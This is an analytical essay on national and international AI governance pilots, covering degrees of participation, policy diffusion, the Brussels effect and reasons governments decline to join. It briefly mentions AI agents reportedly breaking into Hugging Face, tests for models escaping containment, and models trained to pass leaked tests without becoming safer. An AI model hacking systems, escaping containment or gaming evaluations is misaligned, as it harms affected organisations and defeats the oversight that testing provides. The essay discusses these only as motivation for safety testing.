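# National and international pilots in AI governance: why other countries stay out and what brings them in

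## What a governance pilot is and what it means for another country to join

A governance pilot is a time-limited trial of a rule, test or institution, which a government runs to learn whether it works before making it permanent or extending it. Governments have long run such trials for welfare payments and criminal sentences. Some now run them for artificial intelligence, where they may try out a safety test for new models or an office that collects accident reports. Much of the interest is in frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time. A government can try out a measure for these models at home and hope other countries adopt it, or design and run the trial with other governments from the start.

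In *Trying It Out*, a review for the British Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) argued that the word "pilot" should be reserved for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that can still be adjusted. He thought ministers should not run a pilot if they had already settled the policy, because it would be redundant. He separated impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects, from process pilots, which explore how best to deliver it. He counted a pilot that exposes a bad policy as a success, because it may spare the government a larger failure later. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) distinguishes whether a measure is feasible where the government tried it from whether it would work at a larger scale or in another setting. This distinction matters when other countries consider joining a pilot, because a safety test that runs smoothly in an institute with forty engineers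 may be of no use to a country that has three.

### Learning and recruiting

Governments also run pilots to win people over. PIRU, a British policy research unit, reports Jowell's finding that many so-called pilots failed his definition, either because nobody evaluated them or because officials decided before the evaluators reported. *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (2014) examined three English health and social care schemes and found that policy makers seemed to use them mainly to promote government policy, with the evaluation lending legitimacy and helping to convince critics.

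A government may run a pilot to learn whether a measure works or to persuade other governments to join it. Both purposes are legitimate, but they favor different designs. A government that wants to learn has to accept that the trial may show the measure failing, and Jowell advised the ministers closest to a policy to consider keeping their distance from decisions about the pilot's methods and the release of its findings. A government that wants others to join would rather have a pilot that shows the measure succeeding, and a foreign ministry that suspects the pilot was designed for that has reason to discount the results.

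Even an honest and well-run trial may persuade nobody. *The pilot paradox* (Van Buuren, Vreugdenhil and colleagues, 2018) explored this problem in Dutch climate-adaptation projects, and Klimaatadaptatie Nederland's *Spatial Adaptation Living Lab in Dordrecht* explains the idea. A pilot succeeds internally when the team carries it out well and learns from it, and externally when its results are used in later policy. The conditions that favour one hinder the other. A pilot goes well when it is small, has inventive staff and is free from some existing rules, while wider uptake needs full scale, persistent staff and a fit with those same rules. These were local water projects, but the same conflict plausibly arises in AI governance. For example, a host that picks two cooperative developers and suspends its usual secrecy rules will learn a lot about testing, but little about whether Japan could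 do the same under Japanese law.

One of Jowell's cases shows this happening between close neighbours. The Home Office had evaluated three pilots of a new sentence for drug users who steal to fund their habit, and judged it ready for use across England and Wales. The Scottish Executive still ran its own pilots, in Glasgow and Fife, because it wanted to see the sentence work in Scottish courts. It borrowed lessons from the English trial, such as better screening of offenders. It then began a phased national roll-out early, on interim findings, partly because England and Wales had already gone ahead. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choice changes how likely others are to make the same choice.

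### An imagined case

Suppose a country with a capable testing institute starts a two-year trial. Developers give the institute access to each new frontier model some weeks before release, and the institute checks, for example, whether the model can carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape the environment meant to contain it. The country also requires developers to record any serious incident in a national register within days. It then invites Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China to take part.

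France tried something similar in 2026 as president of the G7. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought a high-level group to test frontier models and share information on risks and incidents. The United States was not ready to sign and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to *美国未支持法国提出的G7前沿人工智能安全倡议* (2026), UA.News' Chinese-language summary of reporting by Politico Europe.

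The host in the imagined case has practical reasons to want other countries to join. A few countries, mainly the United States and China, build frontier models that people use nearly everywhere. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, though adoption probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Harm also crosses borders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after agents from OpenAI, an American developer, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A test in one country doesn't prevent harm from a model that a developer elsewhere releases untested. Developers can also relocate. If the host requires weeks of testing and another country requires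 none, a company may launch its next model in the other country, and even the threat of leaving may lead the host to weaken the test. It is uncertain how many companies would move over a testing rule, since staff, chips and investors are hard to relocate, but each additional country that applies the rule leaves them fewer places to go.

### Five degrees of joining

A government that accepts the host's invitation could be agreeing to very different things. The weakest form of joining is to observe. The ministry names a contact, sends an official to briefings and reads the reports. It discloses nothing and can leave without explaining itself. Its main loss may be in status, because it may appear to accept another state's leadership. But it can observe only what the host shares. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that when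 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026, it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date. At that point, a foreign ministry had little to observe beyond the announcement.

The next form of participation is sending experts or data. To send an expert, the ministry has to find a qualified person, release them from other work and decide whether they speak for the government. This can be a light commitment. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Japan and the UAE, nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which gave technical feedback without endorsing any policy. Sending data is harder because someone must clear it for release. The state also begins to face an exposure cost, which is what it loses by letting others see its models, tests, weaknesses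 or facilities.

A contribution of this kind can be substantial and still leave the contributor with little say. In 2025 a network of government AI institutes jointly tested AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes who did what in the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools they needed, and participants translated and annotated material in their own languages. Singapore ran the main tests, issued the annotation guides and led the analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model in the exercise. It distinguishes authority over the framework (what counts as harm and how to score it) from authority over content within a framework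 set by others, and distinguishes both from control of the computing power, funding and model access that a test depends on.

The third degree of participation is to run the same test at home. This takes engineers, computing power and access to the model, and few ministries have all three in house. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five bodies that supplied expertise for the 2025 exercise, including a unit of the national science agency and a university institute.

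Joining also takes a willingness to show other governments how one runs its tests, as an earlier exercise showed. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same openly available model on the same set of school mathematics problems. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the first scores as 96.4 percent for the United States, 94.8 for Britain and 89.9 for Singapore. The teams met weekly, shared code and output logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long they let those answers run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, different instructions to the model produced a gap of almost ten points between the American and British results. These differences arose even though the tests were public and widely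 used and the governments were friendly.

Testing an unreleased frontier model also requires access to it, and the developer's home government may want a say in who gets that access. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had stopped asking American developers not to share new models with Britain's institute before release. If Washington could make that request about Britain, the imagined host cannot assume that the four governments it invites would get access to the models it tests.

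The fourth degree is accepting another country's results, which shifts the work from engineers to lawyers and regulators. The ministry agrees that a test done abroad will count at home, so a developer need not repeat it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for judging whether a country has the capacity for such cooperation, including an accreditation body that belongs to an international mutual-recognition arrangement, a signed agreement with another country that covers AI, and a channel for cross-border disputes. The ministry that takes part in the trial may also lack the power to accept the results. In the UAE, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the strongest evaluation duties are in central bank guidance for financial institutions, which requires outside experts to review the cybersecurity of AI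 suppliers every year. Even if an AI ministry welcomed the host's findings, the central bank could still want its own review.

The strongest degree of joining is to be bound by the outcome. The government commits in advance to act on a failed test in its own territory, for instance by keeping the model off the market until the developer has fixed the fault. This requires a legal power to block a release, officials to enforce it, a way for the developer to appeal, and probably a vote in parliament. Signing a declaration is different, and may require less of a ministry than running one test properly. Canada and five other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security together with ten AI companies, and the companies promised some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*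 notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce these commitments.

The same degrees apply to the incident register. An observer reads the published entries, and a contributor files incidents of its own. A country that runs the same scheme adopts the host's reporting form and definition of a serious incident. One that accepts the host's findings warns its own banks and power companies in response to a foreign entry, without investigating first, and one that is bound must order a faulty system offline. Governments need not go through these degrees in order. A small country with no testing institute could sensibly accept results without ever having run a test.

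### Whose pilot it is

How deeply a country joins a pilot is separate from who owns it. A national pilot is one that a single government designs, runs and judges, whether or not it invites others. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 was national in this sense, despite its name. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a Singaporean government agency, launched the pilot with its parent agency to help codify norms for testing AI applications, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation also reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, and that about half of the 33 came from outside Singapore. Organisations from other countries therefore took part, but this falls short of governments sharing control of the pilot.

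In an international pilot, two or more governments share ownership of the design, conduct and findings. A small-group pilot is an international pilot among governments that already trust one another. The closest current example is the network behind the joint tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Joint ownership is hard to achieve even in this network. Adan and colleagues examined all three of its published exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models.

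A cross-bloc pilot includes governments from rival political or security groupings. The imagined case would become one once Russia and China helped decide what the institute tests, took part in the testing and had a say over what it publishes. If they accepted the invitation but only observed, or sent a few experts to a trial the host had already designed, it would remain a national pilot.

Governments can also run parallel pilots, in which each conducts its own trial at home under a shared protocol and they then compare results. Friends and rivals alike can divide the work this way, and it appeals to rivals because no government has to let foreign inspectors near its models. The 2024 mathematics test came close to this form, but the three institutes got different scores and could explain the gap only after showing one another their code and logs. Rivals who chose parallel pilots to avoid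 that kind of exposure would have to agree beforehand on how much of their work to reveal if their results did not match.

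## The case for starting in one country

A government that starts alone can skip the negotiation that joint arrangements like these require. It can order developers to hand over a model for testing, fine those that refuse and let its own courts settle disputes. No international body has such powers over an AI company. The only binding international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, eight of the jurisdictions it covers negotiated or signed the treaty, but this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI, which means models that can perform a wide range of tasks, including frontier models.

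The host's authority depends on which companies it can reach. The United States and China can regulate most frontier developers where they train their models. Any other host can only set conditions for selling or using a model in its own market, and a developer may decide that a small market isn't worth several weeks' delay. A host may also leave its authority unused. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

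Starting in one country is usually faster, at least when an existing regulator can act without a new law. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, but in 2025 the council that governs Brazil's courts used its existing powers to require that harmful events involving generative AI in the judiciary be reported within 72 hours.

A single government can also correct its mistakes sooner. Suppose the institute in the imagined case finds after six months that developers report incidents late because the form is too long. It can issue a shorter form the next month. Ten governments would have to renegotiate the text they had agreed on, and any that had insisted on a particular question might insist on it again.

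Another reason to start in one country is that policymakers can't learn from a policy nobody has tried, as Shipan and Volden (2008) point out in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counts 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, but most name a kind of test without saying which benchmark to use or what counts as failing. A two-year trial would give other governments at least one worked example, including the thresholds the institute chose, how often models crossed them and what developers then changed.

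If governments wait for international agreement before running a pilot, the pilot may never happen. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites a prediction in a Chatham House paper that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. If that is right, a government that waits for a treaty will start testing after the harm has occurred. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing when they were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted the group to succeed. Governments may behave similarly over AI. If so, a national trial that reduced uncertainty about dangerous capabilities would make a later agreement easier to reach.

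### Four routes from one government to another

The host also wants other countries to follow. Shipan and Volden studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four routes of policy diffusion: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. In *Transnational diffusion* (2012), Gilardi groups the research on countries under the same headings, though he calls imitation "emulation".

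A government learns from another when it adopts a policy because the policy seems to have worked there. In the imagined case, Japan's ministry would want to know how many dangerous capabilities the institute found before release, whether developers fixed them and how long the tests delayed each model. It would be hardest to judge whether the tests had prevented a severe accident, since two years without one would prove little. Officials considering a smoking ban had an easier task, because they could compare cigarette consumption before and after other places introduced one. The incident register might help if it showed that tested models caused fewer problems than untested ones.

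Shipan and Volden used the share of a state's population already living under a local rule as a proxy for learning, which they could not observe directly. They reasoned that wider use gives other cities more to learn from. By that reasoning, the first country to test frontier models gives the others the least to learn from, and each country that follows makes the next decision easier. They also found that larger cities learned better from others, which they attribute to more professional governments. A ministry with no evaluators of its own would probably struggle to use even a very good report.

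Economic competition can spread a policy or stop it. Shipan and Volden measured a city's exposure to competition by dividing the population of nearby cities that had no antismoking rule by the city's own population. A town next to a city five times its size scored 5, and the city scored 0.2, because the town had more to lose if smokers went elsewhere to eat. AI companies can move much further than diners, but size probably matters here too. A small state that hopes to attract developers risks more by requiring testing than a large market that developers need. Competition could help the register spread, because once developers are filling in the host's form, a second country that adopts it gives them little extra work.

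Imitation means copying a policy because of who adopted it, with little thought for its effects. Gilardi recounts how Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list. A country that admires the imagined host could similarly copy its register and require companies to report to an institute the country doesn't have. Shipan and Volden found that imitation's effect faded sooner than the effects of the other routes, so a host relying on prestige should expect followers early or not at all. It should also expect few from a rival bloc.

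Coercion means that one government pressures another into a policy. The American cities are a poor guide here because the coercion came from their own state governments, which could forbid them to pass stricter rules. No government has that power over Japan or China. The closest international equivalent is to attach conditions to something the other country wants. Gilardi reports that the European Union's conditions for membership worked well until the 2004 enlargement and less well afterwards, while Latin American governments that depended on World Bank money still departed from its pension advice. The imagined host could reserve access to its computing power for countries that adopt its test. This might persuade a small country with no other supplier, but probably not China. Gilardi thinks coercion falls outside diffusion properly defined, and Gilardi (2016) lists only the other three routes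 as matters of consensus.

A government can follow any of these routes without joining the host's pilot. Japan might decline to join but study the results and write its own testing rule. A host that mainly wants more models tested should be content with that. If the host wants to pool incident reports or have its results accepted abroad, it still has to persuade Japan to take part.

### The Brussels effect

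A large market's rules can spread even if no other government acts. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. A company that has to meet European rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. The standard example is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* summarises J. Christoph's argument that firms rebuilt their storage and consent systems for Europe and then had no economic reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere.

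Christoph doubts that AI rules will spread as easily. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model. A rule that forces changes to the model itself would be an exception. M. V. Iradukunda, cited in the same study for the opposing view, argues that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already does this. Its safety measures apply to the model, so adapting them for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. However, the code binds only the companies that sign it.

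In the imagined case, the test would therefore have more effect abroad than the register would. If the institute finds that a model can escape its containment and the developer retrains it, users in Tokyo and Abu Dhabi probably get the repaired version too. But a company can report incidents to the host and tell other governments nothing. And if the host's rule covers only the host's market, the company can release the model elsewhere first.

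Even when the Brussels effect works fully, companies adopt the host's rule but no other state joins the pilot. Japanese users might get a safer model, but Japan's ministry would have no test reports and no say in what the institute looks for. Japan would not even be observing, which is the weakest of the five degrees of joining. If the host repealed its rule, or separate versions became cheap to make, the developer could drop the safeguard in Japan without breaking any Japanese law.

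Companies that comply with a foreign country's rules may later persuade their own governments to adopt them. Gilardi describes the political scientist David Vogel's "California effect". When California tightened its car emission standards in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, manufacturers had to comply or lose the market. Vogel argued that exporters who have paid to meet a foreign standard gain an interest in having their own government impose it. There is some evidence for this kind of influence through trade. Countries whose main trading partners protect labour rights tend to strengthen their own protections, although Gilardi notes that the effect is larger on laws than on enforcement.

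Foreign rules can also give a government a reason to do nothing. Switzerland has only one instrument in the twenty-jurisdiction study, and the expert reviewers attributed this to its reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. A country that already benefits from the host's tests might do nothing for the same reason.

### Starting small in several places

Supporters of a national start don't have to assume that one country's example will be enough. Mengesha argues for polycentric governance, in which several authorities each act at their own level without waiting for a central one. This approach could begin with domestic registries, bilateral arrangements and pilots in single sectors. Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic for now, because rivals won't share their assessments or weaknesses and disagree about what to regulate.

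Mengesha's registry, unlike the imagined host's, would hold plans filed in advance by AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies. Each plan would state what the filer would do in a given emergency. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A minimal version needs a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

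Mengesha argues that small schemes can matter even while important countries stay out, because lasting international regimes often begin locally and grow through overlapping coalitions, provided the early members make their procedures compatible, which is easier than making them identical. Mengesha grants that no scheme can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but thinks an imperfect one now is better than a perfect one later, particularly when institutions have to learn by practice. The imagined host could proceed in steps that would each be useful on their own: opening its register at home, agreeing on a few common fields with Japan, and then trying the form on banks with the UAE's central bank.

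Mengesha leaves the question of exactly how small schemes would grow into larger ones to later work. American antismoking laws offer some evidence on whether such growth happens. *Bottom-Up Federalism* examines whether local laws make state action more likely, by building momentum, or less likely, by relieving the pressure for it. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical* reports that local policies spread to the state level where legislatures were professional and health advocates were strong. Growth therefore depended on a capable body above the cities and on people pressing it to act. Japan and the UAE have no shared legislature above them. The network of government AI institutes might fill part of that role, but it can't pass laws.

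Starting separately can also make later cooperation harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that India's computer emergency team sets a six-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while Brazil's courts have 72 hours. Under Korea's guidance, financial companies should immediately report even potential incidents. Several countries route AI incidents through older systems for cyberattacks, money laundering or data breaches, and a model could fail badly without triggering any of them. Governments that build registers this way may be unable to combine them later, so they need to agree on common fields early.

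### What twenty jurisdictions built separately

The twenty-jurisdiction study is the best available test of what happens when governments start on their own. It covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, from Kenya and Peru to Britain and Singapore. None of them hosts a frontier developer, and the researchers left out the United States and China because they do. Russia is also missing, so the study covers only two of the four governments that the imagined host invites, Japan and the UAE.

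Five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills until 30 July 2026 and found 101 that dealt with general-purpose AI. They broke these into provisions and sorted them into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating and verifying AI, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to do what and whether it was binding. They recorded 382 provisions in total, along with 205 absences, where a completed search of an area found nothing. An AI model proposed much of the coding, the researchers checked it against the original texts, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

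The jurisdictions converged on subject matter. Eleven have something in all four areas, if EU law is counted for France and Germany, and only South Africa has nothing in any. They differ widely in legal form. Korea has a general AI statute and a decree under it, Britain and Australia spread their rules over many lesser documents, and Chile and Nigeria each have a single bill that has not passed. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding ones, and ten jurisdictions have none. The study's abstract describes this as convergence on "form" and divergence on "force", which is a little misleading because the study also found divergence in legal form.

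Scope diverged too, so similar-sounding rules in two countries may not cover the same models. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a type of it, and fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and Korea add a threshold for the computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations therefore falls under the EU's strictest duties but outside Korea's class.

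Japan has 25 provisions across all four areas and none in binding law, though a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The UAE has 32 provisions, including 15 on evaluation but none on reporting serious incidents. The imagined host's test would relate to existing provisions in both countries, but its register would be new to the UAE.

The study found signs that countries do follow one another's examples, though often only in part. Other jurisdictions have taken up the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its separate category of general-purpose models by name. One expert described the Chilean government's revised bill as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. Universities, businesses and civil society groups all opposed the bill at the hearings, and it has stalled. Gilardi reports that countries tend to copy a concrete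 model with few changes, whereas a loose principle tends to produce similar reforms that each country carries out differently. This may explain part of the pattern. If the imagined host wants results it can compare with Japan's, it should publish a complete test protocol, including the pass marks, and not merely show that testing is a good idea.

The study also gives a practical reason to act at home first. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The researchers point out that governments can close such gaps on their own, before any international agreement. Britain, for example, would not need other countries' consent to give its institute the power to block a release.

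It is much harder to say whether the common subject matter came from one country's example. The researchers chose their four areas partly from EU, OECD and G7 documents and then searched for provisions that fitted, so their method built in some of the similarity. The study also covers a single point in time and does not trace who copied whom. Governments wrote much of this material between 2023 and 2026, and they may just have been reacting to the same new models. Gilardi warns that such common shocks can look like diffusion. Where governments did borrow, the researchers think they drew on a small set of international reference points, which supports joint work as much as a national start.

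The study also records only the rules that governments wrote, not pilots or what officials do in practice. In its data, a country that copied a foreign test but refused to join the trial behind it would look the same as one that joined.

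## Why other governments stay out of a national pilot

A government can copy another country's test without joining the trial behind it, and many governments do neither. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations on AI governance, although there are hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles. Governments have several reasons to refuse an invitation like the imagined host's, and the host can address some, but not all, of them by changing the pilot.

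### Results from another country

An invited ministry may doubt that the host's results would hold under its own laws and politics. For example, developers might hand over their models early because the host's courts can fine them heavily. A country whose courts lack that power could run the same scheme and receive no models to test.

The most detailed evidence on how well pilot results generalize comes from China, where the central government often tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. Just over half of them became national policy.

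Wang and Yang found that test sites were richer on average than non-participating places in 80.7 percent of the experiments, measured by income per head in the year before each trial. The national planning commission had said that sites should be fairly representative. Political incentives explained nearly half of this bias towards richer places. Local leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more trials, and when a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned 28.8 percent more experiments there.

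Local governments also tried harder during a trial. They spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area being tested, and this extra spending did not appear elsewhere when the policy went national. Their leaders had a strong incentive, since taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 percent higher chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one was not.

The central government did not fully allow for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at test sites that had good luck unrelated to the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled because of its terrain and national interest rates, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If a reshuffle during the trial brought in a local leader with much stronger career incentives, the increase was 7.1 points. Once policies reached places outside the trial, their effect on local economic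 growth was 74 percent smaller. These figures come from the working paper, and Wang and Yang (2025) report the same three patterns in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

One of the experiments let provinces deal directly with county governments, bypassing the prefectures in between. The first counties to take part were rich, and richer counties benefited from the reform, while the economies of poorer counties that took part did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that a national roll-out would have had a net effect of about zero, although results from the early sites alone would have given good reason to recommend one. The central government never extended the reform to the whole country.

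These findings apply only partly to national governments. The imagined host resembles a favourable test site because it has a capable institute, probably cooperative developers, and a reason to put its best staff on a trial that foreign governments are watching. Other governments should therefore expect its results to look better than their own would. They can't use 74 percent as a discount, though, because that figure describes economic growth in Chinese localities, not how well AI testing works. The incentives also differ, since Chinese local leaders are trying to impress superiors who control promotions and the host has no superior. Wang and Yang also contrast their results with research that found little of this bias among the American states that lead in policy innovation. On the other hand, Chinese provinces have a common legal system and ruling party, unlike Japan and the UAE, so a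 policy may lose more of its effectiveness when it moves between countries than between provinces.

It is less clear that officials discount evidence from abroad. Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policy professionals to choose between programmes for raising enrolment rates. The professionals preferred a locally tested programme unless the estimated effect of one tested in another region was 5.8 percentage points larger. That is a large gap, since the total effect of many such programmes is smaller. However, the sample was small, with 156 people from five workshops according to World Bank slides.

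Two larger studies suggest otherwise. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and valued larger samples more, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

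Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed pairs of invented programmes with randomly varied features to 1,713 American local officials. The location of the evaluation had relatively little effect on what officials recommended, even when it was outside the United States. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none, and 8.9 points more likely to recommend one when politics at home were favourable rather than unfavourable. They also tended to assume that a programme with a large effect had been better evaluated and would work more widely, even when its other features were the same. Only 0.7 percent of the officials contacted took part, so the sample may be unusual.

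If foreign ministries think like these officials, the host may struggle to persuade them, because it can't easily show a large effect. A ministry would also ask whether its own parliament and developers would accept the scheme, which a report from the host can't show.

The host's findings about a model are more likely to apply in other countries than its findings about its own institutions. A model that can break into a server in the host's laboratory can probably do it in Tokyo too, although its test score can change with the language and the testing software. How promptly companies report incidents depends on local fines, habits and lawyers, so other governments have more reason to doubt that results from the host's incident register will apply to them.

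A ministry may learn more about the register from rough records at home than from excellent ones abroad. Pritchett and Sandefur's *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* found that, for policies such as microcredit and education, estimates from ordinary local data were closer to the truth than estimates from experiments done elsewhere. A host that takes this seriously would encourage Japan to run the register at home for six months rather than rely on the host's figures.

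### The host's questions and the host's verdict

The host also decides which questions the pilot studies, so a ministry that joins spends its engineers' time on the host's priorities. The host's institute looks for dangerous capabilities, but the UAE might care more about how the model behaves in Arabic, and Japan about how many developers delayed a Japanese launch. A Chinese regulator might want to test for politically forbidden content, which the host would probably refuse.

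Governments can also draw different lessons from the same results. Gilardi (2010) studied how governments responded to other countries' cuts in unemployment benefits. Right-wing governments were more likely than left-wing ones to copy the cuts if experience abroad suggested that a government could make them and still be re-elected. Left-wing governments were less likely than right-wing ones to copy them if the cuts seemed to go with higher unemployment. Because this evidence is about national governments, it bears more directly on the imagined case than research on cities does. A host that reports only the dangers it found may persuade governments that already worry about them but not those that worry about investment.

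Some officials may not want to look at a pilot's results. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) put two experiments into national surveys of American municipal officials. They described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered the officials a chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Stressing that the policy had worked, or that members of the official's own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance. Officials who would normally support the policy were less willing to learn from cities run by the other party.

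It is uncertain how well these results apply to rival states. An American mayor who dislikes a policy can ignore it, but Russia and China employ people to read what rivals publish and might study the host's report more closely than friendly governments do. The bias would probably appear later, when officials decide whether to believe the report and whether they can be seen acting on it. The remedy may apply to rival states better than the other results do. A government that distrusts the host may be swayed more by news that a country it trusts has used the test than by another report from the host.

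Better evidence sometimes narrows political differences in what policymakers find convincing. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes a study of local policymakers in which conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing. The difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash transfers, however, conservatives were still less persuaded than others, even by strong evidence.

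The host can answer part of this objection without sharing control. It can publish its questions and pass marks before testing starts, commit to releasing unfavourable results and let outside engineers repeat a sample of the tests. These steps make the findings harder to rig, but they don't give the UAE any say over which dangers count or whether a model with a partly repaired fault should pass.

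Requiring everyone to do things the same way can also make a scheme worse. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces Chinese policies through millions of documents from 2004 to 2020 and finds that tighter central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. The host has far less power over other countries than Beijing has over its provinces. But if the host required every participant to use its form unchanged, some would probably complete it badly and others would probably refuse.

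### Status and exposure

Joining may lower a government's status even if the pilot itself is harmless. When a minister appears at the launch of another country's programme, people at home and abroad may conclude that the minister's country is following the host's lead. This matters most to a government that claims leadership in the same field. China, for example, would find it hard to present its AI institutions as a model for others while sending its developers' products to a rival's laboratory for grading. Because status depends partly on rank, the host can't fully compensate China with money if the arrangement itself shows who is in charge.

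For some governments, joining another country's pilot may raise their status rather than lower it. A small country with a new AI institute may gain standing by working alongside a famous one, and would want the publicity. The effect on status can also depend on how a government takes part. A technical agency can send an engineer to a workshop without anybody reading it as a change in foreign policy, whereas a signature by the head of government will make the news. The host can limit any loss of status for participants by giving the pilot a dull name, holding meetings in other countries and letting participants announce their own results. It can't remove the loss entirely while it runs the pilot, because the people whose opinion matters will still know which country is in charge.

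Exposure is harder to reduce with tact. If a Chinese developer submits an unreleased model, the host's engineers learn what China can build before the public does. If the Chinese institute contributes its own tests, the host learns what that institute can detect, and therefore what it might miss. The tests may also leak to developers, who can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

The register would expose other weaknesses. Suppose an AI system at a Russian power company misreads demand and cuts power to a district. A useful report would include the system's name, an explanation of the error and how long the operators took to notice it. A hostile intelligence service reading it would learn where the company was vulnerable. Removing those details would protect the company but leave other operators less able to prevent the same failure.

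Even friendly governments can find it awkward to show each other their mistakes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes could reconcile their scores in 2024 because they were willing to do so. An institute would be less willing if it expected a rival to quote its first, mistaken score in a speech.

The host can respond by asking participants to share less. They could test a model that anyone can already download, report incidents a year late, or submit only whether a system passed. Each option protects sensitive information but makes the findings less useful. A delayed report doesn't help a bank running the same faulty system now. The best arrangement is probably to share findings freely about public models and harmless incidents, and to leave out unreleased models. But the host would then lose the part of the test it cared about most, at least with governments it doesn't trust.

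### Reading the results without joining

If the host publishes its findings, other governments can read them without losing status or risking exposure. Waiting for the report makes sense for each of them, but if every government waited, nobody would run the pilot.

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* describes governments that choose between policies without knowing at first how well each will perform. In one version of the model, they learn only from their own experience. In the other, they also learn from one another's experiments, which gives a government a reason to let its neighbour go first. Wang and Yang note that this free-riding tends to produce too few experiments in federal systems, whereas Chinese localities competing for promotion may run too many.

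No central authority rewards countries for experimenting, so free-riding probably matters more between states than between Chinese provinces. The imagined host has already decided to go ahead, but it can't easily charge others for the results. It could reserve the most useful parts, such as the test software, the logs and early warning of faults, for participants. That would make joining more attractive but slow the spread of the safety measures the host wanted other countries to adopt.

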